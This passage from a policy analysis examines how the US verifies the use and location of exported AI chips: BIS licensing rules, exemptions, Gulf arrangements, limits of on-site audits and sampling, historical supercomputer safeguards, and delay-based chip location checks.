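Section 744.24 also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts to provide restricted companies with computing power above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, which needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Whoever has the chips must obtain the licence, including an operator that bought them second-hand and never dealt with the exporter. An exporter that ships without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement, as lawyers explain in National Law Review (2026). Data centres that already provided this much computing power before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence.

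These duties extend the promise to the period after export, which the older definitions of military use covered poorly. They still depend on the operator to notice and report a change. If the operator of the hypothetical cluster replaced its tenant in the sixth week, the supplier state would learn of it from the operator, from a supplier that asked, or from intelligence.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power was not in itself subject to the export regulations, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over remote access, and that Congress has not passed the bill. A court might therefore find that BIS lacks the power to impose parts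 of the rule. An operator could use this doubt to resist the rule's demands, especially with its own government's support.

### When a data centre will not supply customer information

Exporters must now collect information about how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. WilmerHale writes that a refusal to provide this information gives the exporter "presumptive knowledge" of a violation, while an article by lawyers in National Law Review calls the refusal a red flag that the exporter must resolve before proceeding.

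Both descriptions are partly right. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* quotes the relevant text, Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1). If the data centre declines or is unable to provide enough information, this is "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'", unless the exporter can resolve it before going ahead. In practice there are three steps:

1. The exporter asks how the data centre screens its customers and who owns them.
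2. If the data centre does not answer adequately, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a restricted use.
3. The exporter must either resolve the doubt before shipping or get a licence.

The presumption penalises silence, which is unusual in this field. It gives an exporter that wants the sale a reason to press the data centre for names, whereas otherwise the exporter might do better not to ask, because ignorance would be a defence. A data centre with a legitimate reason for secrecy, such as a local privacy law, faces the same presumption as one hiding a customer, since the rule covers inability to disclose as well as refusal.

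However, the presumption is about the exporter's state of mind at the time of a sale. It doesn't establish how the chips have been used, and it doesn't give anyone the right to inspect the data centre. If the operator of the hypothetical cluster stopped answering questions once all 50,000 chips were running, its supplier would probably need a licence to ship more, but the training run could continue. The information also comes from the data centre's own files, so an operator can satisfy an exporter with complete screening records even if a dishonest tenant has filled them with false names.

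### Recommender systems as a test of civilian-use declarations

The November rule has one exemption based on how the chips are used. No licence is needed if the computing power serves only "commercial recommender systems", such as an online shop's. BIS's reason is that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat". A Chinese retailer could therefore use thousands of advanced chips in a foreign data centre without a licence for that use, by declaring that the work is commercial.

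To qualify for the exemption, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content, according to the definition quoted by Holland & Knight. It does this based on factors such as users' behaviour and past purchases. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that a system that generates text, images, audio, video, software or other new content does not qualify. A shop that also ran a chatbot on the same chips would therefore lose the exemption.

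To use the exemption, the supplier has to file a report with BIS. According to Katten, the report includes the customer's name, the total TPP provided and the checks the supplier carried out. None of these items measures what the chips compute. BIS can investigate a report it doubts, but the exemption does not require a visit, workload logs or a technical test. The report is therefore a use certification, and the person who files it may never have seen the data centre.

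This is a missed opportunity, because once an inspector recognises a recommender system, its purpose is almost certain, which is true of few other workloads. The inspector would still have to confirm the word "exclusively", which is harder because it means accounting for all the other work the chips could have done.

Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H100s in Brazil to run its recommender system. The chips total about 32 million TPP, well above the threshold. Suppose also that they are idle for eight hours a night, while shoppers sleep. At 40% utilisation, they could do 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP in one night, and in seven nights they could train a model the size of the one behind ChatBIT. The report would give the correct customer name and TPP, and the chips would run the recommender system as declared for two thirds of the day, so only a record of activity at night could show that the declaration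 was false.

The exemption's duration is also in some doubt. Katten notes that the introduction to the rule separately lets operators that serve recommender systems continue for 90 days, after which they need a licence. This seems to conflict with the exemption, and the firm advises clients to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### The Gulf arrangements

The United States has also approved large exports to the Gulf on terms that companies and governments negotiated in private. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, backed by binding assurances to the American and Emirati governments. The companies described the assurances only generally, as commitments to secure and responsible development, and did not publish the agreement.

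In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each chip counts as one B300, each approval covers about 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice the computing power of the hypothetical cluster. The department said both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements but did not specify them.

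BIS then issued a rule for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in July 2026, and the November rule affected the country again. BIS's summary of the November rule lists new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Holland & Knight, advanced chips sent to the UAE also need a licence, unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities. The supplier state makes its main judgement about those entities in advance and does not repeat it for each shipment.

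The public therefore knows who got the chips, roughly how many, and that some reporting takes place. It doesn't know what the reports contain, whether American officials may enter the data centres, how much notice they must give, or whether tenants have to declare what they train. Outsiders can't tell whether the private terms are much stricter than the published rules or require little more than customer screening and physical security.

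### A programme with inspections that BIS has removed

For two years, US rules included a public scheme for approving foreign data centres in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created this scheme, the Data Center Validated End User programme, in autumn 2024. A data centre that passed a review could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it had to accept on-site reviews by US officials and report regularly to the Bureau.

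The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the programme in two, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. "Universal" status let companies from the United States and certain allied countries build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation. "National" status let companies from other countries not under an arms embargo build data centres in specified places.

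Universal status came with conditions that were still in the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations in August 2026. A company had to give 60 days' notice before it moved chips between countries under its authorisation or built a data centre in a new country. A company from one of the listed allied countries could place no more than 25% of its computing power outside that group. These conditions concern where the chips are and who owns them, so an inspector could check them by counting chips, without asking what a tenant was training.

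The November 2026 rule removed the data centre programme along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, though the general Validated End User programme remains. BIS can still require inspections in individual licences, as it may have done for the Gulf. But the regulations no longer contain published terms designed for data centres, under which an operator accepts inspections in exchange for easier access to chips. A host state considering whether to admit inspectors can no longer use those terms as a public model of what it would be agreeing to.

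### Who uses the chips and what they are for

Most of this suggests that US rules now depend more on who uses the computing power than on what it is for. The clearest example is the November rule, whose threshold and screening requirement both concern who the customers are and who owns them. The five-country licence requirement exempts recipients from the United States if the supplier reports to BIS every month. According to National Law Review, the report covers the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, but not what the chips will compute.

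The January rule fits this reading less well, because an applicant could break its non-military promise by supplying a civilian company that does military work. Under that rule BIS does ask about purpose, but it collects evidence mainly about identity.

Using headquarters as the test makes sense because an official in Washington can often look up where a company is based and who owns it without the host state's consent. But the test can restrict civilian uses and miss military ones. Under section 744.24, a Chinese company needs a licence to train a customer-service chatbot on 1,000 H100s in Europe, while a European arms company doesn't need one under that section to train a targeting model on the same chips, although other rules may apply to it.

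Private contracts can also require more than the rules do. Katten advises data centre owners to obtain statements from customers about how they will use the chips, including whether they will train models. It also recommends contracts that forbid use by restricted companies and give the owner the right to audit, suspend or terminate. These rights could open more of a customer's work to inspection than anything in the published rules. But they belong to the owner, who earns money from the customer, and the supplier state can't exercise them.

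Suppose the tenant of the hypothetical run is a local company in Malaysia with no owners, customers or partners from restricted countries. The chips need a licence to enter Malaysia unless the recipient has a US parent. Section 744.24 itself requires no licence, and the exporter holds a file describing how the operator screens its customers. The supplier state can then say who is supposed to be using the 50,000 chips. Unless the licence contains additional terms, the state has no statement of what the run is, how large it is or who will receive the weights.

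## What an on-site audit can and cannot show

The exporter's file on the hypothetical run names the people who should be using the 50,000 chips. To check this, the supplier state could require an on-site audit as a condition of the licence, in which inspectors visit the data centre, examine its equipment and records, and question its staff. American officials have made such visits for decades, including to supercomputers that US companies sold abroad for civilian work. These officials have been much better at finding out where a machine is than what it is used for.

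Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, distinguish inspections of data centres from inspections of AI developers. At a data centre, inspectors would assess the size of the site and whether its hardware follows the rules. At a developer, they would interview staff, audit documents and training records, and possibly review code. Verifying the hypothetical run would require both kinds of inspection. If the tenant rents the chips remotely, its engineers and contracts may be in a different country from the chips, and the supplier state would then need the consent of two governments.

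The table lists the stages of such an audit and the claims that each could support.

| Stage | Claims it can support | What inspectors still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and entry | None directly | Nobody removed evidence before they arrived |
| Inventory | Location, part of completeness | The chips stay there after the visit |
| Logs | Completeness, identity of the run | The operator's logs are genuine |
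| Contracts and payments | User, parts of purpose and custody | There is no secret side agreement |
| Interviews | User, purpose, custody | The staff know the truth and tell it |

### Notice and entry

A host state's terms for admitting inspectors affect what they find. *Export Controls* (2004), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, compares the terms in four places. Hong Kong let American officials check whatever they liked without telling the authorities. Russia didn't ask for notice either, although some state bodies wanted to clear visits in advance. India refused access to some sites until 2003. China had protocols for every visit and, according to US officials, limited the number of visits each year.

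Even close allies have kept American inspectors out. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the United Kingdom, Germany and France did the checks themselves and sent the results to Washington. This works if the supplier state trusts the host's inspectors, but it is of little use if the supplier suspects the host government.

China's terms were the strictest. Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, testimony to the US Senate by a GAO official, describes an arrangement that the two governments reached in June 1998 for checks on high-performance computers:

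- China treats an American request for a check as non-binding.
- A Chinese ministry carries out any check.
- American embassy and consulate staff attend only if China invites them.
- China decides when a check takes place, and whether it takes place at all.
- Nobody may check a computer more than six months after it arrives.

Under the last term, if the operator needed four months to install and test the 50,000 chips, the right to ask for a check would expire about two months into the hypothetical 90-day run. Inspectors could not visit during the final month or any later run on the same chips.

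Short notice matters more for checking how chips are used than for checking where they are. An operator with a day's warning can stop a job and delete its files, but it would struggle to put 500 missing chips back in their racks.

Inspectors also have few powers once inside. The Commerce Department's special agents can make arrests and execute warrants in the United States, but GAO notes that they can't conduct investigations during these visits abroad. They can ask for a record, but they can't search for it if the operator says it doesn't exist.

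### Inventory and sampling

Counting every chip in a large data centre would take a long time, so inspectors would probably check a random sample against the exporter's shipping records. A "gap" is a chip on the list that the operator can't produce. If the list has N chips, g of them are missing, and the inspectors check n different chips, then:

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − [(N − g)/N × (N − g − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − g − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

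Each fraction in the brackets is the chance that the next chip is present, given that all the earlier ones were. When the sample is a small part of the total, the product is close to (1 − g/N)^n. If 500 of the 50,000 chips are missing, the chance that 300 checks find none of the missing chips is about 0.99^300, or 0.05. The inspectors then have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

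| Missing chips | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | What the missing chips could do in 90 days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | About 200 | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 500 | About 300 | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 50 | About 2,900 | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 5 | About 22,500 | 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP |

Under the November 2026 rule, a restricted company may use roughly 750 chips without a licence. That is the number in the first row, so an inventory could detect a loss of that size with little effort. Smaller losses are harder to detect and can still matter. With fifty chips, a developer could repeat the training of the Llama 2 model behind ChatBIT in about 90 days.

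The formula assumes a random sample, so the inspectors have to draw it themselves, after they arrive, from a list that the operator didn't write. If the operator suggests which rooms to visit, or has time to move chips between rooms, the 95% figure no longer holds. The formula also assumes that inspectors never mistake a fake or relabelled chip for a real one.

Inspectors can overestimate how much they have checked if they count chips rather than servers. Suppose each server holds eight chips, and the operator removed the 500 missing chips by taking out whole servers. Inspectors might open 38 random servers, count all 304 chips inside, and believe they have done their 300 checks. But the chips in a server are either all present or all missing, so the inspectors have done only 38 checks, and their chance of finding a gap is about 32%. They would have to open about 290 servers to reach 95%.

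If inspectors check a random sample of 300 chips and find every one, they can conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the chips are missing. This supports the claim about where the chips are on the day of the visit. It is weaker evidence that all work has been declared, because it rules out only undeclared work on removed chips. All 50,000 chips could be in their racks and still be used every night to train a second, undeclared model.

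### Logs, contracts and payments

To find out about such a model, inspectors have to look at records of the jobs the machines ran. A data centre's logs normally show which job ran on which machines, and when it started and stopped. In the hypothetical run, 50,000 chips working for 90 days provide 108 million chip-hours. If the logs assigned only 100 million of these to the declared run, inspectors would ask about the other 8 million. At 40% utilisation, those could supply about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than seventy times what the Llama 2 model needed.

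A mismatch in the operator's log may have an innocent explanation, such as repairs, failed starts or testing. A dishonest operator could also edit the log to remove the mismatch. Wasil and colleagues note that data centre inspections would probably detect unauthorised training only if the chips themselves kept activity logs. If the chips don't, inspectors can compare the operator's logs with records held by others, such as the tenant's invoices or the electricity company's bills. This helps only if these parties haven't colluded with the operator.

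Contracts and payment records may show who pays for the training run, who owns the weights afterwards, and whether the tenant has promised a copy to anyone else, which logs can't establish.

Past inspectors often did not read records. In 1998 GAO reported that the United States could attach conditions to a computer export licence, including inspection of logs and outputs, short-notice visits to review the programs on the machine, and remote electronic monitoring. These conditions would be sensible for an AI data centre today. But Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered monitoring ultimately the exporter's responsibility.

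The users did not always know the conditions they had agreed to. For its 2004 study, GAO contacted 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia that had received American goods under licence. Only five had a copy of the licence conditions. Nine reported that the visiting officials had not asked about compliance with the conditions or tried to verify it. When asked for its licence conditions, one company in India produced the sales contract. If the hypothetical licence forbade the tenant to pass on weights, inspectors would first have to check that the tenant had seen the clause.

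A lack of training caused some of these failures. GAO surveyed the 35 special agents who had taken part in checks, and 26 replied. About two thirds found it easy to assess compliance with licence conditions on digital computers, but about three quarters did not find it easy for information systems, including software. More than three quarters had no training in electronics, telecommunications or information security.

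Expert inspectors did better. In one case, Commerce trained a team of engineers for a day on semiconductor manufacturing tools, then sent them to China to examine exported equipment, where they determined that the company had complied with its licence. Engineers who knew how frontier training runs work could similarly tell whether a log was plausible, for example by checking whether the pattern of restarts looked like that of a real run. But a licence for a semiconductor tool may set physical conditions, such as the size of the features it makes on a chip, while a training run has no equivalent physical property that would show its purpose.

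### Interviews

Inspectors can ask an engineer what data the model was trained on, ask the finance director who paid for it, and check whether the answers are consistent. Interviews are one of the few parts of an audit that directly address what the compute is used for, and they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider interviews simple and well precedented, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how well the people involved can lie.

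How well interviews work should also depend on how many people are involved. Suppose that 20 people at the tenant know of a secret military customer, and that each has a 5% chance of revealing it in an interview. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one person reveals it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If only three people know, it falls to about 14%. These numbers are invented, but interviews probably work better against a large conspiracy than a small one. Concealing a second training run would probably require many engineers to keep quiet, whereas only three executives might know of a plan to hand over the weights later.

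The chances may not be independent either. A host state that wants to protect the run can send an official to sit in on every interview, or threaten to punish anyone who talks. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews to reach employees whom a government has cut off from whistleblower channels. Inspectors would need to speak to people alone and choose them from the full staff list, for the same reason that inspectors, rather than the host, choose the chips.

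### What inspectors may not see

Wasil and colleagues expect governments to object to intrusive inspections over privacy and sovereignty. A workable audit would therefore have to keep some records closed to inspectors, and each restriction weakens a particular claim the audit can support.

If inspectors can't see the tenant's training data, they lose the evidence most likely to reveal a military purpose. If they can't see the other customers' files, they can't tell whether a job in the log belonged to a bank or a shell company, so they can verify the user claim only for the declared tenant. Without access to the weights, they can't test whether the finished model is the one the tenant described.

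A host state might give inspectors an extensive tour of the building without giving them access to any of these. The inspectors could count every one of the thousands of machines, but they would learn hardly anything about how the machines were used.

### How the American checks have worked

The Commerce Department calls a visit like this after delivery a post-shipment verification. A favourable result means officials found the item at the right location and saw no discrepancy between its stated and actual use. GAO examined the department's work for fiscal years 2000 to 2002. In that period, the department approved 7,680 licences for 14 countries of concern, including China, India and Russia. Almost all the licences had conditions, and the department completed checks on 428 of them, or about 6%.

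The officials rated 82% of these checks favourable, but a favourable rating did not always mean that an agent had seen the item. In 62 cases, about one in six of the favourable ratings, the item was somewhere else, was portable, or had become part of another product, so the rating rested on documents or on the company's word. In another example, officials visited an Indian importer of thermal cameras rather than the companies that had bought the cameras, and had to rely on what the importer told them. Nearly a quarter of all the checks took place at importers' premises.

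An auditor of the hypothetical run could make the same mistake by asking the operator about the tenant's customers, whom the operator knows only through the tenant.

Unfavourable results had limited consequences. The department put 53 companies on an internal watch list after 81 unfavourable checks worldwide, but a company on the list could still get licences. Officials told GAO that none of their closed enforcement cases had begun with a post-shipment verification. The department thought GAO overestimated the checks' role in ensuring compliance and underestimated their value for later licensing decisions.

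These figures are more than twenty years old and don't describe the programme's current size. They also cover all kinds of goods, from chemicals to cameras. There is an older and closer precedent for large computers.

### The Cray that forecast the monsoon

In the 1980s, India wanted American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon, but the same machines could help design nuclear weapons. American and Indian negotiators were deadlocked for a year before they reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*.

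When the two governments signed in October 1987, India had to accept a weaker model than it had asked for. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reports that India got the one-processor Cray XMP-14 instead of the two-processor XMP-24. An Indian minister told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of India's parliament, that the two models used identical processors. The United States had thus restricted the amount of computing power rather than the type, much as the 2026 rules' thresholds do.

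The computer went to a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi under strict conditions and stayed under direct US security until 1994 (Martin and Raghuram, 1996, *Fray over Cray*). Some evidence suggests that the safeguards worked. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993), a Washington Post article, cites an Indian newspaper report that scientists who wanted to use the machine for "urgent calculations" for combat aircraft and missiles were turned away.

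Cray's officials cited this report to defend the safeguards planned for a second sale to India, so they had an interest in making such safeguards look good. The scientists in this episode also asked openly, so it doesn't show whether the centre's own staff could have run a forbidden program labelled as a weather forecast. Still, it is a rare public example of a condition on use having an effect while a machine was in service.

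The arrangement had advantages that an AI data centre would lack. It involved a single computer at one site with one declared task, and security stayed for years rather than a day. Scientists who wanted to misuse the computer apparently had to ask for access. A tenant of the hypothetical cluster could log in from another continent, and the cluster's declared task, training a general-purpose model, would look the same if the customer were military.

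American officials saw the difficulty with remote users at the time. *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, an advocacy group that favoured strict controls, describes a dispute over a Cray supercomputer that many researchers in Israel could use through an open network. Cray believed weapons designers would avoid the machine because they wouldn't want to expose their data on such a network. An official who opposed the sale replied that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access". Cray's argument is weaker for a modern data centre, where operators sell confidentiality and typically can't read their tenants' data.

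The second sale to India failed. Cray built a $10 million supercomputer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but the US government spent two years arguing over how to prevent its diversion to nuclear weapons and missiles. According to Auerbach, India gave up waiting in December 1992. By then it had developed its own supercomputer, the Param, by linking up to 256 small computers. It could use the Param in its nuclear programme without restrictions.

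People drew opposite lessons from the failure. An official at the US Chamber of Commerce called it a "horror story" for both trade and non-proliferation. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project, said that India's need to build its own machine vindicated the policy. Auerbach reports that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy. By 1998, however, GAO judged that India's capacity to build such computers still lagged well behind that of the United States, Japan and Europe. Safeguards had probably denied India some computing power, but they left suppliers with no right to see how India used the machines it built. A supplier state that demands intrusive audits today risks the same result if the host can buy chips elsewhere or make its own.

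### Machines that reached Russian weapons laboratories

Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy gave a false reason for wanting American supercomputers. It claimed at first that it needed them to model the environment, but its minister, Victor Mikhaylov, later admitted in a letter to the US energy secretary that a computer would be used to "confirm the reliability" of Russia's nuclear arsenal, according to the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*. Large computers are useful for environmental modelling, so an inspector who found climate software on the machine would have had no reason to doubt the ministry's original claim.

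In January 1996 the US government relaxed its rules to let exporters ship many high-performance computers without a licence if they judged the user to be civilian. GAO reports that 17 American computers then went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of violating export law and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Because the computers had left without a licence, no official had approved the user or set conditions that an inspector could have checked.

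Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before they shipped a computer above a certain speed to a country of concern, and other agencies had ten days to object. The department also had to visit every such computer after delivery, whether or not it had needed a licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) sets out what the inspectors had to find out:

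- the computer's serial number and, if possible, whether anyone had upgraded it;
- its current address and a contact person, if somebody had resold it;
- whether its use matched the stated purpose;
- who had remote access to it, and why;
- whether the security looked too strict for a commercial site;
- any sign of a military owner or operator, or of work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

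Several of these questions would still be useful, but two are now less so. Strict security used to be unusual for a company, but a developer of frontier models has good commercial reasons to guard its weights. Remote access is normal in a rented cluster, so inspectors would learn nothing from finding it and would have to look into each user.

The visits fell far behind. The table gives the results for computers exported in the first year.

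| Country | Computers exported | Checks completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| All others | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

China accounts for most of the shortfall. It allowed no checks on the 105 computers that had arrived before the June 1998 arrangement, and another 82 had come without the Chinese certificate it required. But the department had also completed only about half of the checks outside China. It told GAO that the visits were taking staff away from investigations, and that the task would soon become impossible as computers got cheaper and more powerful.

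The department reported that all 104 completed checks were favourable, but this result left out a likely violation that the programme had detected. In a check that the department counted as incomplete, officials had found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. Readers of such results therefore also need to know what happened in the audits that were not completed.

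### What GAO concluded about location and use

GAO concluded in 1998 that the visits verified a computer's location but not its use. Experts at the Department of Energy's laboratories, which run some of the largest computers in the United States, said a computer's use was easy to conceal. They doubted that the visiting officials could determine it, partly because the officials had no training in computers. Inspectors could in principle establish use by reviewing data inside the machine, but GAO expected this to be costly, intrusive, and dependent on sophisticated analysis.

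Johnson repeated this conclusion to the Senate two years later, but limited it to visits "as traditionally conducted". Those visits were brief, and the officials were not computer specialists. A team of engineers that spent two weeks with the logs of the hypothetical run could do much better. They might establish that a large training run took place on the declared dates, and that the logs leave no room for a second one. But they would still depend on records the operator had kept, and the weather centre and the weapons laboratory could have had equally orderly logs.

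In August 2026, Bureau of Industry and Security regulations still required a Security Safeguard Plan for certain exports of high-performance computers, to ensure that people use them for peaceful purposes. Such a plan creates duties, but inspectors may not enforce them. In the 1990s, inspectors could have used similar duties to demand logs and outputs, but by 1998 they had stopped asking for them.

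### The case for sending inspectors anyway

People who favour audits can accept most of this and still argue that inspectors are the best available option. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that most of the technical methods they survey need years of research before they are usable. They argue that physical access can often replace these methods. Chips that can prove their location may not be ready, but inspectors can already count chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

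Physical access can sometimes also let inspectors limit how chips are used. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would let a finished model answer questions in text, but would not let the groups exchange the corrections that a large training run needs. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. In the hypothetical case, this would not help during the declared run, which needs fast connections everywhere, but it could help afterwards if the operator said the chips were now only serving customers and agreed to have them rewired.

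These are good replies on location and on some questions of completeness, which are matters of equipment. They don't help with purpose, since a camera can't show who will receive the weights. They also depend on consent. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments strongly want the agreement to work, which is reasonable for a treaty against shared dangers but doubtful for a host state that wants chips and would prefer not to be inspected.

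The other argument for audits is that the risk of discovery deters cheating, a point Mittelsteadt makes about imperfect verification in general. Roughly, cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of discovery multiplied by the resulting loss is greater than the gain. If the operator would lose ten times what it could gain, a chance of discovery slightly above one in ten should be enough to deter it. GAO criticized the checks but accepted that they may have had some deterrent value.

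No one knows how large that effect was, because there is no record of the violations it prevented. The supplier state may also find a host state harder to deter than an operator. An operator whose business depends on American chips would probably take even a small risk of discovery seriously. But a host state that wants a military model may value it far more than the next shipment of chips, and it can reduce the chance of discovery by choosing when the inspectors come, which rooms they enter and whom they meet.

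## Counting the chips and confirming where they are

A host state that controls when inspectors arrive can weaken every part of a visit, so the supplier state also needs ways to find the chips between visits. Chip smuggling is already a large problem. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, nine times the number in the hypothetical cluster. The estimate is rough because nobody knows what share of smuggling has been detected.

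Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who with two colleagues at CSET had compared five ways to check where chips are: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They judged whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and one form of geolocation, which measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal, met all four criteria.

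### Registers, seals and video

All these methods need a list of which chips should be where. Without one, an inspector who found a chip might not know whether it belonged there, and might not notice that another was missing. A register would hold each chip's serial number, owner, declared site and public cryptographic key. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends pairing location checks with a central register of this kind.

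A register stays accurate only if it is kept up to date. Feldgoise points out that each sale on a chip's way to its user is an opportunity for smuggling. An operator could also report 500 working chips as scrap and sell them, unless it had to hand over any chips it reported as broken. Printed serial numbers are easy to copy, so it is safer to verify each chip's identity using its key.

Seals and cameras can provide evidence of what happens after an inspector leaves. A tamper-evident seal shows whether anyone has opened a server, and a camera at the loading bay shows equipment leaving. But an inspector needs access to the site to install them, and technicians in a cluster of 50,000 chips would constantly break seals to make repairs. The inspector would then have to match each broken seal to the operator's own repair records.

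Chip companies have used a more thorough method in the past. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, employees watched a production run at the factory, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. The article calls this method expensive and open to abuse. It would also be hard to use for millions of chips.

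In a video walkthrough, an auditor in another country tells someone at the site where to point the camera. The auditor might pick a server at random from the register and ask to see its serial number within a minute or two. Avellar and Grunewald consider this cheaper than a visit but easier to manipulate, for example with AI-generated video. It would work better for clearing up a discrepancy with a cooperative operator than for checking a host state that might be hiding a training run.

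### How a delay check works

A satellite positioning receiver reports where it is, and a cheat can feed it false signals. A delay-based check, also called ping-based location verification, is harder to fool because it relies on the time a signal needs to travel:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
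3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the register.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the signal had at most 2.5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is at most 500 km away. The chip can't prepare its answer in advance, because the answer depends on a random number in the request.

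This result holds even if the host state controls every cable, because the host can slow a signal but can't make it travel faster than light. However, the 500 km would become 750 km if the signal travelled by radio, which moves through air at close to 300,000 km per second. A supplier state that distrusts the host should use the 750 km figure.

### Network delay and precision

The chip needs time to sign the number, cables rarely run straight, and busy network equipment holds signals in a queue. All of this adds to the measured time and makes the chip seem farther away than it is.

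Suppose the hypothetical data centre is 40 km from a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur. The signal takes 0.4 milliseconds for the round trip, but if other delays add 4 milliseconds, the server measures 4.4 milliseconds, which places the chip within 440 km. That range includes Singapore and part of Sumatra but not China, whose southern island of Hainan is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur. The supplier state could therefore rule out a move to China but not to Singapore.

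If the other delays added 20 milliseconds, the limit would be 2,040 km, and the server could no longer rule out Hainan even though the chip had not moved. The forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* identifies network congestion as a cause of such false alarms. Repeating the question and keeping the fastest reply would reduce them, because congestion can only add time. Using several landmarks would narrow the area further, since the chip has to be within range of all of them. These measures would not help much at a data centre 50 km from the Chinese border.

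The method also depends on the chip keeping its key secret, because a reply shows only that something holding the key is near the landmark. Scher and Thiergart describe key extraction as the main security issue, since someone with a copy of the key could fake the chip's location. For example, a smuggler could leave the key on a small computer in Malaysia and ship the chip to China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

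Chips that are switched off can't reply. If repairs kept 1% of the 50,000 chips offline on a normal day, an operator could remove 500 chips and report them as under repair without raising the number that don't reply. Someone would have to follow up on the chips that don't reply, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay checks first, then video or a visit when something looks wrong.

They also warn that the method provides little information during shipping and storage. US authorities have secretly placed tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

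Delay checks seem cost-effective despite these weaknesses. The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and Feldgoise says the method has serious limitations. He recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on suspicions.

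### Two tenants in one building

A signal travels 100 metres of fibre and back in one microsecond. Ordinary variation in network delay is much larger, so the response times a landmark server measures can't show which end of a data centre a chip is in. They therefore can't be used to distinguish a bank's machines from those of an arms company in the next room.

Better clocks wouldn't show who is using a chip. The operator could rent the same chip to a bank on Monday and an arms company on Tuesday, and it would send a valid reply from the same place on both days. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly objects that a GPU in Singapore could be running services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article treats this as a reason not to track chips. It is a good argument against relying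 on location alone, but a supplier state would still want to know if the GPU had left Singapore.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Registers and delay checks cover only chips that the supplier state knows about. To find a secret data centre, the state could search satellite images for heat, large buildings and new power lines. Scher and Thiergart consider tracking the chips more reliable because their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. A covert site may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several smaller sites. But tracking has to start before any chips go missing, and the supplier state has already lost track of several hundred thousand.

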